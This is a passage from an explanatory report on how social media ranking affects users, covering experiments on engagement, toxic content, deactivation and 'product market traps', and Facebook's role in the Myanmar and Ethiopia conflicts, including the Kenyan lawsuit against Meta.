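*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order. They rated the emotions in each one and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

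The table gives the average difference in ratings between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary from tweet to tweet.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
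| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, which made them both happier and angrier than a plain chronological list did. But the political tweets it chose were much angrier than those in the chronological list, and people liked them less. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, but the extra time evidently didn't show that they wanted the political tweets that came with it.

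Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's tweets according to that person's answers. The new feed contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A feed that gave people what they say they want might therefore do little to meet society's need for less hostility between factions.

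The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and each rated only about twenty tweets from a single moment. Twitter's ranking also influenced the chronological list, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. This influence probably makes the measured differences too small.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score posts on X for 19 values from a well-known psychological theory, such as caring, tradition and pleasure. In the feeds of 47 Americans, pleasure and novelty were the strongest values. Values that concern the individual scored 4.1 on average, compared with 1.6 for those that concern other people. The participants then set sliders to show which values they wanted more or less of. The resulting order of posts had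 almost no relation to X's own order, with an average correlation of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. They had no chronological feed for comparison, so pleasure and novelty may dominate because people post about them so much. The sliders also ignored subject matter. A fan of both football and kindness who asks for more kindness will get kind posts about any subject, so the new order is likely to look very different from X's. Participants were asked to recognise the feed they had designed, but nobody measured whether they enjoyed it more. They and the others in the experiment recognised it 63 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50.

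### The 2020 election experiments

The largest body of evidence on the other side comes from experiments run around the 2020 United States election. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) summarizes two of them. Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, and Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much content people saw from like-minded sources. The chronological feed reduced engagement, as one would expect if ranking holds attention well, and people also saw less uncivil content. Yet their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly over up to three months. Nyhan and colleagues likewise found no measurable change in attitudes.

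These results are strong evidence against the idea that ranking quickly turns ordinary users into partisans. They don't contradict the Twitter audit, in which people reported how they felt immediately after reading a tweet, because a post can annoy someone briefly without changing how they feel about the other party months later. The results also don't show that users were content with the ranked feed, since a feed can waste people's time without changing their politics.

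The main criticism, which Milli and colleagues make, is that each experiment changed only its participants' feeds. Politicians, publishers and friends kept writing for the ranked feed. If the parties that complained to Facebook were telling the truth, someone with a chronological feed in 2020 was still reading posts that people had made harsher to suit the ranking. To measure that effect, researchers would need to change the ranking for a whole country, or at least for a large community whose members mostly read each other. Three months is also short compared with a decade of use, and by the autumn of 2020 American voters had heard plenty about both parties from other sources.

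### What happens when toxic posts disappear

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested how hiding toxic content changed people's use of social media. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic text from 391 of them, without notice, for the next six weeks. Software estimated what share of human readers would call each post or comment toxic, meaning roughly rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and the extension hid anything above 30 percent. This removed 7 percent of what these users would have seen and lowered the average toxicity by 73 percent.

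People then used the sites less. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9 percent, and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there. On Twitter they saw 6 percent fewer. The overall effect was small, as an index of all kinds of engagement across the three sites fell by only 0.054 standard deviations. The average toxicity of what users wrote also fell, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter, although the extension did not hide anything they wrote themselves.

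A supporter of revealed preference would say that these people had lost something they wanted. To check, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments, though they were not paid extra to do so. The researchers also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts again. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked the hateful posts and clicked out of curiosity. There was no such difference for swearing, and people found the posts with swearing more entertaining than the cleaner versions. The extension hid both kinds of post. Hiding hateful posts probably benefits users, while hiding swearing may only make the feed duller.

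Engagement may also have fallen because any interference with a finely tuned feed makes people leave. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that Nyhan and colleagues altered Facebook's feed without changing how much time people spent on it. However, their own participants were heavy desktop users, and people who mostly use phones might react differently.

Kalra (2024) found a bigger loss of engagement in a much larger experiment in India, with 5 million users of a video app similar to TikTok. Replacing the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts reduced exposure to toxic posts about minorities by 27 percent and use of the app by 35 percent. But a random feed also takes away the cricket and cooking videos that people open the app for, so most of the drop in use may have nothing to do with toxicity. The experiment is better evidence that ranking gives people a lot that they come back for than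 that toxic posts keep them on the app.

### Who pays for a calmer feed

With toxic posts hidden, people in the browser experiment saw 2.3 fewer advertisements a day on Facebook. Advertisers there paid about $6.72 per thousand advertisements in the United States in 2022. At that price, hiding toxic posts would cost the company about 1.5 cents a day per user, or $5.60 a year. If 100 million users reacted the same way, it would lose about $560 million a year.

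There is little evidence on whether advertisers would make up the difference by paying more to appear in a cleaner feed, and what exists suggests they might not. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers complained about the content near their advertisements, and the average price of a thousand advertisements there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023. By 2024 it had risen to $2.23. Prices change for many reasons, but this doesn't look like a lasting penalty for the content.

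Competition makes the problem worse. When the extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, people spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where it hid nothing. A company that cleans up its feed alone may therefore lose some of its users' attention, and the advertising money that comes with it, to competitors. Part of the benefit also goes to people who pay the company nothing, such as those who would otherwise have received ruder replies from its users. This is an external effect, like the protection that one person's vaccination gives the neighbours.

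Some improvements to a feed do not reduce engagement. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. Milli and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment in which moving posts hostile to political opponents further down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Companies have good reason to make such changes once they know about them, and the main complaint against Facebook is that it was slow to make them.

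A company has less reason to change its feed when the change reduces users' attention, because it can measure that loss within weeks, while the benefit hardly appears in its accounts. Newser reports that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, resisted some of his staff's proposed fixes to the 2018 ranking because he worried that people would engage less.

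## Are people better off because social networks exist?

Economists can value a free product by offering people money to give it up. If someone would quit Instagram for a month for $50 but not for $40, a month of Instagram is worth between $40 and $50 to them. They pay nothing for it, so all of that value is consumer surplus. By this measure, social networks bring large benefits. But people who are paid to quit tend to feel slightly better afterwards, and some users would pay for a network to disappear.

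### What people want to be paid

Researchers ask each person for the least they would accept to quit, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the person's figure, the person gets the full offer and has to quit. If it is lower, nothing happens. People do best by telling the truth under these rules, whereas they could name any amount if they were simply asked for a figure. Suppose someone's true figure is $50. Saying $80 wouldn't raise the payment, which the computer sets, but could make them miss an offer of $60. Saying $20 could mean having to quit for only $30.

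In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow found that the median Facebook user wanted about $100 to stop using it for four weeks. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that American college students wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram. Only about one user in ten would leave without being paid. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans from $50 billion to more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year.

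These figures depend on income, as willingness to pay does. They also assume that people know what a network does for them and that one person's use doesn't make anyone else worse off.

### What happens when people leave

The 2020 experiment paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than people who stayed.

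*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger experiment, run in partnership with Meta before the 2020 United States election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and had agreed to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for the first week only. Because everyone had to leave for a while, both groups saw themselves as part of a deactivation study, so neither had a special reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. After the election, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

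Leaving Facebook improved an index of these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional well-being to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so the effect of leaving Facebook was about 22 percent as large, and that of leaving Instagram about 15 percent. The Instagram result may be due to chance, because it no longer met the researchers' own standard of significance once they adjusted for having tested 61 outcomes.

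The averages may hide larger effects on some groups. Leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 most, while leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations for women aged 18 to 24. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are better treated as leads for further work than as firm findings.

Data from participants' phones show that people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but moved about three-quarters of that time to other apps. People who left Instagram moved all of their 20 minutes to other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares using Instagram with spending a little more time on TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. It provides very little evidence about life without social networks.

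Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave these networks couldn't take part, so the results exclude the people who value them most.

People care about more than their mood, which is one reason they want money to give up social media even though using it makes them slightly less happy. Someone might put up with an irritating feed because it brings news of a sister abroad or helps them sell furniture. They might also find it hard to stop, or be afraid to leave while all their friends stay.

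### How much use comes from weak self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much of their social media use people would have avoided if they could stick to their own plans. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Part of social media use is evidently habit, because using it less for a while makes people want it less later.

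To measure self-control, the researchers also let a random group set daily time limits on their own apps. Once reached, a limit blocked the app for the rest of the day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 percent set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks of the experiment. Having this option reduced average use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

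The 22-minute estimate leaves out the effect of habit. Scrolling today makes people want to scroll more tomorrow, so a person who stopped overusing the apps would gradually want them less. When Allcott and colleagues included this in an economic model, they estimated that weak self-control causes 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 percent of the total. They reported in 2026 that the effect varies widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

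The estimate comes from volunteers who answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram at the start of the pandemic. It covers web browsers as well as social networks but leaves out TikTok, and short-video feeds have spread widely since. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, and the same option would probably have had less effect if people had to find it in their phone's settings. But the estimate rises when the researchers adjust the sample to look more like the American population.

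Even so, the loss from weak self-control is much smaller than the measured benefits. Allcott and colleagues value it at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year. Across 254 million American users, that is $20.3 billion a year, less than half of the lowest estimate of the surplus from a single platform. The loss is small compared with the amount of unwanted use because the minutes people would cut are the ones they value least. Someone who meant to spend an hour on Instagram but spent an hour and a half can regret the extra half hour and still be glad of the hour they planned.

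Participants also predicted their future use of the apps fairly well. The control group underestimated it by only about 4 percent. This gives some support to the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves that people can foresee how a visit to a feed will go.

### How a popular product can make its users worse off

A network could still make its users worse off if everyone had perfect self-control. Imagine a campus where every student has the same preferences. The value of a month to each student, in dollars, is:

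- 0 if there is no network.
- −30 if the student is off the network while the others are on it, because everyone else hears about parties and jokes first.
- −10 if the student is on the network with the others, because keeping up with it is a chore.

Each student joins, since −10 is better than −30. Each would pay up to $20 to stay and would want at least $20 to leave. On a campus of 1,000 students, the standard measure therefore shows a benefit of $20,000 a month. Yet each student is $10 worse off than if the network had never existed, a total loss of $10,000, even though nobody has made a mistake or given in to temptation. This is a product market trap, a product that many people use because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

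The standard measure compares being on the network with being the only one off it, when it should compare being on the network with having no network at all. Being the only one off it is $30 worse than having no network. That $30 is an external effect on anyone who stays out, but the standard measure counts it as a benefit of joining.

A company can earn more by making this effect worse. Suppose it adds posts that vanish after a day, so that anyone who is away misses them, and this lowers the value of being off the network to −50. Students would then pay up to $40 to stay, even though the network is no more useful to them than before. Bursztyn and colleagues give the iPhone as an example from outside social media. It shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones, which may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't own one.

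### Paying to make everyone leave

To find out whether real networks are like this, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth recruited American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main sample included 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, as well as students who didn't use TikTok or Instagram. After a practice round about Uber, each user valued four weeks off the app in three situations:

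1. The student leaves alone, and everybody else stays.
2. The student decides whether to leave after the researchers have offered money to all other participating students at the same university to do so.
3. One student, chosen at random, decides whether all participating students leave, including the student who decides.

In the third situation, the researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for leaving, so that the student deciding wouldn't have to worry about harming them. Students first chose between everyone leaving and everyone staying, with no money for themselves either way. Those who wanted everyone to leave were then offered money to let everyone stay. A student who refused $40 but accepted $60 counted as willing to pay $50, in the sense of turning down that much money to have everyone leave.

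The table gives the results for TikTok and Instagram. A minus sign means that users would on average pay to have everyone leave.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users want to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users want when others get offers to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment users want for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users who would pay to have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |
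| Non-users who would pay to have everyone leave | 83% | 56% |

These averages fit the campus game. If a campus without TikTok counts as $0, being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24. Leaving while everyone else stays is $55 worse, or −$79. For Instagram, the figures are −$6 and −$53.

The students valued each app less when others might leave, as one would expect of a product for keeping up with friends, but they still wanted nearly $40 to give it up. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people might enjoy being among the few on campus who see the latest trends. Whatever the reason, an agreement to quit together would be hard to keep, because each student would be tempted to go back once everyone else had left.

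The results for navigation apps were very different. Users on average wanted money both to give up the apps alone and to have everyone give them up. Only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them, according to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*. So the questions did not simply lead students to call for a ban on whatever product they were asked about. However, students wanted less money to have everyone give up navigation apps than to give them up alone, although hardly anyone feels left out for not using one. Some of the same fall in value for TikTok and Instagram may likewise come from a dislike of big technology companies, or from a wish that other people would look up from their phones. The fall was significantly larger for Instagram than for navigation apps, so the harm of being left out may still explain part of it.

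### How strong is the evidence for a trap?

The case is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median Instagram user wanted $10 for everyone to leave, so a slightly different sample could turn the average of −$6 positive. The sample probably overrepresented people who dislike the apps. Its users were 72 percent women, with an average age of 21, and many students had refused to take part in a study about giving up an app. In the Instagram study, 57 percent of those who agreed to take part said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Among those who refused, the share was 39 percent, which is still high for a product they use.

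Although 60 percent of TikTok users would pay to have everyone on campus leave the platform for four weeks, only 33 percent said they would rather live in a world without it. Some of the 60 percent may have wanted a month's break with company, which is a milder wish than wanting TikTok never to have existed. But a liking for breaks can't be the whole explanation, because fewer Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave for four weeks (46 percent) than would prefer a world without Instagram (57 percent).

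The researchers had promised to go ahead at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students, but they did not recruit enough anywhere, so the deactivation never happened. They admit that their wording may have come close to deception. Students in the Instagram study put the chance that recruitment would succeed at 45 percent on average, and those who thought success more likely were no more eager to keep the app. But all the figures are predictions, and nobody knows how the students would have felt after everybody had left for a month.

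Bursztyn and colleagues argue that a campus-wide deactivation understates the benefit of removing a network completely, because many friends off campus would still be using it. Students estimated that about 60 percent of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow students. The argument is reasonable for fear of missing out. But over a longer period, people could also lose touch with distant friends or lose income from the app, losses that matter little over a month.

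Removing one network would also send people to others. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 in January 2025, when a law was about to ban TikTok in the United States. Participants said how much money they would want in return for giving up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat, both if TikTok closed for everyone and if they alone had to leave it. All three apps tended to be worth more to them if everyone lost TikTok, partly because they expected friends and video makers to move. The paper also describes a challenge in which more than 800 University of Chicago students limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they saved, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps, though there was no control group. A campus that got rid of TikTok might therefore end up in the same trap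 on another app. The −$24 is the value of TikTok to its users when other networks are available, so it can't be added to the figure for Instagram to give a value for social networks as a whole.

The students' stated reasons only partly support the theory. Among users who would prefer a world without the platform, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok mentioned fear of missing out when they explained why they still used it. On TikTok, 33 percent mentioned addiction, so weak self-control also matters there. But when Bursztyn and colleagues asked Instagram users how they would feel if they alone left, 38 percent of those who wanted Instagram gone mentioned fear of missing out, compared with 41 percent of those who wanted to keep it. Another 35 percent of those who wanted it gone said they would hardly mind being the only one off it, which, if they meant it, makes it hard to see what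 traps them there.

The deactivation experiments raise a similar doubt. The students' valuations imply that quitting alone should be much worse than staying. Yet people who quit Facebook or Instagram while others stayed felt slightly better, if their feelings changed at all. These findings may not conflict, because the experiments involved different people, and someone in a good mood can still miss an invitation that mattered. But Bursztyn and colleagues accept that students may overestimate how much they would miss. If so, some students could make themselves better off by quitting on their own.

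Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 is the closest thing to a test of a social network on whole campuses. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found in 2022 that students' mental health got worse when it arrived. Because everyone at a college could join, their result includes effects on students who didn't, which experiments on scattered individuals miss. But Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the finding may not apply to the networks people use now.

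The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that people must be better off with a product just because they use it, but it does not prove that the average user is worse off. TikTok may well leave many American students worse off, but nobody has asked adults in general what they would pay to have everyone leave. Facebook's older users might miss the network more than students would and worry less about being left out.

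### What free access did for poor households in Colombia

Most of these experiments took place in the United States, where people have cheap data and many other things to do in the evening. For someone on a low income, a free network might be a rare source of useful information, but it might also encourage spending that the household can't afford.

Facebook's Free Basics programme offers some evidence on whether social networks make people better off. It is an example of zero-rating, which lets phone customers use chosen services without paying for the data. When Free Basics reached Colombia in January 2015, its services included Facebook, Wikipedia, weather forecasts and advice on health, farming and saving. Even 100 megabytes of data a week, enough for about four hours of browsing, cost a Colombian at the poverty line more than 10 percent of their income.

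*Access & Excess* (Sayer, 2018) compared poor households near a tower of Tigo, the only mobile network that carried the programme, with similar households that only other networks covered. It used surveys from before the launch and from a year after it. Sayer hypothesised that better information might change people's total spending, and that an audience on social media might lead them to spend more on things worth showing off, such as clothes, grooming, entertainment and holidays.

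Sayer found no statistically significant change in total spending. But he estimated that among households that went online because of the programme, the share of spending on things worth showing off rose by 12.2 percentage points. The average share before the launch was about 14 percent, so this rise would nearly double it.

That is a very large effect for one year of limited internet access, and there are good reasons to doubt it. When Sayer compared only households near the edge of Tigo's coverage, the estimates ranged from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 5.1, and none was statistically significant. These comparisons were less precise, but matching similar households showed no effect either. Households near Tigo towers were also more likely to be online before the programme began. Sayer calls the evidence tentative.

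If the effect is real, it resembles the trap, because one family's new clothes make the neighbours' old ones look worse, and everyone may spend more without anyone gaining status. In a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44 percent of people who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without the brand. But new clothes and a holiday can be good for a family, and the Colombian data do not show whether people were happier or healthier.

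The standard measure would not settle the question for poor users either. A Colombian at the poverty line lived on the equivalent of about $187 a month at American prices, and might give up Instagram for far less than the $47 that American students wanted. This could mean only that the person needs the money more. If a dollar counts for more to a poorer person, a smaller sum could represent a larger benefit, or a larger loss.

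### The dispute over teenagers

The effect of social media on teenagers' mental health is even more contested. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) warn that heavy users are at risk, especially in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. They note that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago, and that social media use grew a lot over the same period.

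However, a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) finds that young people use social media in similar ways around the world, and that differences in how its use relates to well-being do not explain the large falls in these countries. It also finds that, for girls in the United Kingdom and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use.

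Most of the evidence consists of correlations like these, which can't easily show how much social media causes unhappiness and how much unhappiness causes social media use. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from their experimental results in unpredictable directions. Experiments would be more reliable, but the large deactivation studies and the study of the trap enrolled only adults.

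## Why were social networks offered in countries in crisis without being fitted to them?

Facebook was at the centre of online life in Myanmar when the army attacked the Rohingya minority in 2017, and many Ethiopians relied on it for news during the civil war of 2020 to 2022. Two years before the attacks in Myanmar, the company had four moderators who could read Burmese. Opening the service in another country cost the company very little, but making it safe there cost money for each new language, and poor countries brought in little advertising revenue to cover that.

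### Myanmar comes online

The army ruled Myanmar for nearly five decades, and few people could afford a phone. At the start of 2014, a SIM card cost about $200, more than an average household spent in a month, according to *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020). Two foreign phone companies entered the market that year, and the price fell to about $1.50. The share of people who used the internet rose from 0.23 percent in 2011 to 39 percent in 2019.

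Many people in Myanmar hardly distinguished between the internet and Facebook. Smartphones came with the app installed, and phone shops set it up for a small fee. Most people had little experience with web browsers, and most of what they could read in their own languages was on Facebook. They also used it to book bus tickets and doctor's appointments. When the president resigned in March 2018, his office announced it first on its Facebook page.

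Facebook also offered Free Basics, the zero-rated package that Sayer studied in Colombia, in Myanmar from 2016 to 2017. The phone company hopes that people who try the internet this way will later buy data. Facebook gets users before they can afford a data plan, and a rival that arrives later has to win them away from a network their friends already use. This can make sense for Facebook even where advertisers pay almost nothing per user, if it expects the country to get richer. But Free Basics can't account for most of Facebook's growth in Myanmar, because it started two years after SIM prices fell and didn't last long. Rio treats it as one of several things that strengthened Facebook's position.

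Published counts of Facebook's users in Myanmar differ widely. Rio gives about 18 million for August 2017, while some news reports that year said more than 30 million. The lower figure is more believable as a count of people. Myanmar has about 53 million inhabitants. If 39 percent of them used the internet in 2019, that is about 21 million people, so there can hardly have been 30 million on Facebook two years earlier. There could have been 30 million accounts, though, since Rio notes that having two was normal and that people often opened a new one when they got logged out. Even the 18 million figure leaves out people who heard about posts through family and friends.

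### Five years of warnings

The phones arrived in Myanmar, a mostly Buddhist country, as hostility towards Muslims was growing. The Rohingya are a Muslim people from Rakhine State, in the west, whom the government leaves off its official list of national races. Violence broke out there in 2012 after the alleged rape and murder of a Buddhist woman, and attacks on Muslims followed in several other towns. Ma Ba Tha, a nationalist network led by monks, used Facebook to spread its message. The army also used Facebook to spread its message, and taught its officers how to use the site for propaganda.

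People began warning Facebook about this in 2012. The following year it hired its first Burmese-speaking moderator, someone who finds posts that break the platform's rules and removes them or limits their spread. In 2014 a rumour on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay, Myanmar. When the government couldn't reach anyone at the company, it blocked the site. Facebook's staff then made their first visit to the country, at the government's invitation. After that they visited about twice a year, and the company managed its work there from Australia.

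Beginning in 2014, local groups from Myanmar travelled to Facebook's headquarters in California for at least five briefings. They asked the company to hire people who knew the country. In 2015, with a historic election coming, Facebook increased its number of Burmese-speaking moderators from two to four.

With so few moderators, Facebook relied on local groups to report emergencies but gave them no formal way to do it. The groups sent emails and chat messages to policy staff who didn't know the language, had no authority to act, and worked different hours. Rio says that when Facebook did remove a post, it usually took more than 48 hours, by which time the post had already had its effect. Early in 2016 the monk Wirathu, one of Ma Ba Tha's leaders, posted a six-minute video that re-enacted the 2012 rape and murder. People viewed it more than 120,000 times before Facebook took it down, and others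 then uploaded it again. Wirathu came back under at least three successive profiles before Facebook banned him permanently in January 2018.

Facebook had too few people who could read Burmese, and crude software could not make up for the shortage. In May 2017 the company removed large numbers of posts that contained a slur for Muslims of South Asian descent. The same word forms part of the Burmese for "chickpea" and "chair", so harmless posts disappeared too. At the same time, Facebook left up other posts that it should have removed.

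### The attacks of 2017

In August 2017 Rohingya insurgents attacked police and army posts, and the army began what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026), the court found that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya.

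The judgment also dealt with Facebook, although the court had no power to rule on a company's conduct. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) reports that the judges looked at 43 pages run by or linked to the military. The commander-in-chief's office's page had about 2.9 million followers. Between July and December 2017, more than 10,000 items of hate speech appeared on 36 of the pages. The court counted this campaign as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent, and said that the campaign and a history of discriminatory laws had together created an atmosphere "conducive to the violence". But it voted fourteen to one to reject the claim that the posts were themselves direct and public incitement to genocide.

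Solomon wants Meta held to account, and the judgment gives him strong evidence that the army used Facebook in its campaign, but weaker evidence that Meta's own choices made the campaign more effective. The army had long experience of spreading propaganda through leaflets, books and sermons. Rio, who is very critical of Facebook, accepts that it is hard to tie the events in Rakhine to particular posts, though the statistical evidence on violence is a separate matter.

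Some of the danger had nothing to do with how Facebook ranked posts. In September 2017, while the army was still attacking Rohingya villages, two sets of messages spread across Myanmar on Facebook's chat service, Messenger. One warned Buddhists that Muslims would launch a holy war on 11 September. The other warned Muslims that Buddhist extremists would attack them on the same day. Local groups suspect the army was behind both. Ranking posts differently wouldn't have stopped the messages, because users forwarded them to one another. No one was in place to notice the two matching rumours and quickly warn people that they were false.

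In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook had been too slow to act in Myanmar, and promised more staff. By then the company had "dozens" of people reviewing Burmese posts. Later that year it banned military and Ma Ba Tha accounts and published an independent assessment of its effects on human rights there. According to Rio, it hired its first staff from Myanmar in early 2019, about seven years after the first warnings.

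### Ethiopia

Facebook could no longer claim inexperience when war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. It had also received a specific warning. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts that David Kaye, then the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, visited Ethiopia nearly a year before the war. He urged social media companies to keep in regular touch with Ethiopian officials and civil society groups, and to give those groups a way to get quick responses to dangerous posts.

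The war killed hundreds of thousands of people, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). Ethiopian news organisations hardly covered the areas where the fighting was, and people used Facebook to find out what was happening there.

Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the neighbouring Amhara region. In October 2021 a post that spread widely on Facebook identified him as a Tigrayan and accused him of links to the party whose forces were fighting the government. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* that his home address also appeared online. Commenters called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

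The legal group Foxglove, which supports a lawsuit by his son, Abrham Meareg, says in *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* that Facebook ignored Abrham's pleas to take the posts down. If so, speed was hardly the obstacle, since even a slow system could have removed a few reported posts in three weeks, as long as the reviewer could read them and understood what it meant to call a man a Tigrayan in that town at that time.

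Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it did not want to lower its measure of meaningful social interactions, the engagement target it adopted in 2018. If so, the ranking objective affected safety work as well as the feed. Ethiopian organisations that Meta had enlisted to report dangerous posts also complained that it was complacent about their reports. Meta says that it invests heavily in moderation and works with partners who know the country.

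### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham Meareg filed his case in Kenya on 14 December 2022, together with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International. Tekle says he can't safely go home after Facebook posts falsely called him an agent of the Tigrayan party. They want the court to order Meta to stop promoting viral hate, to employ enough moderators in the relevant languages, to set up a fund for victims and to apologise.

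Meta has argued that a Kenyan court should not hear the case. In The Standard's *Facebook's Ethiopia Sh250b hate speech case puts Big Tech under test*, a company lawyer says that the events took place in Ethiopia and that Facebook operates under the laws of Delaware. Under its terms of service, disputes also go to American courts. In April 2025 the High Court rejected these arguments, holding that it had jurisdiction because Facebook's posts were being reviewed at a centre in Nairobi when the case began. Sama, an outsourcing company, ran the centre and did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023).

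Meta appealed. On 12 November 2026, the High Court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence that the plaintiffs wanted to add. No news of the outcome seems to have appeared by early December. Nearly four years after the filing, the two sides are still arguing about where the case belongs and what evidence it may include, and the claim that Facebook's ranking contributed to Meareg's death remains untested. Meanwhile the 2022 truce in Tigray has collapsed, Gathimba reports, so someone is needed as much as ever to deal with such posts.

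Under the ruling on jurisdiction, Meta can be sued in Kenya because it had moderation done there. By Meta's account, Sama stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the case began. Whatever the reason, the ruling also gives companies that want to avoid African courts a motive to keep their moderators elsewhere, further from the places they need to understand.

### What one more language costs

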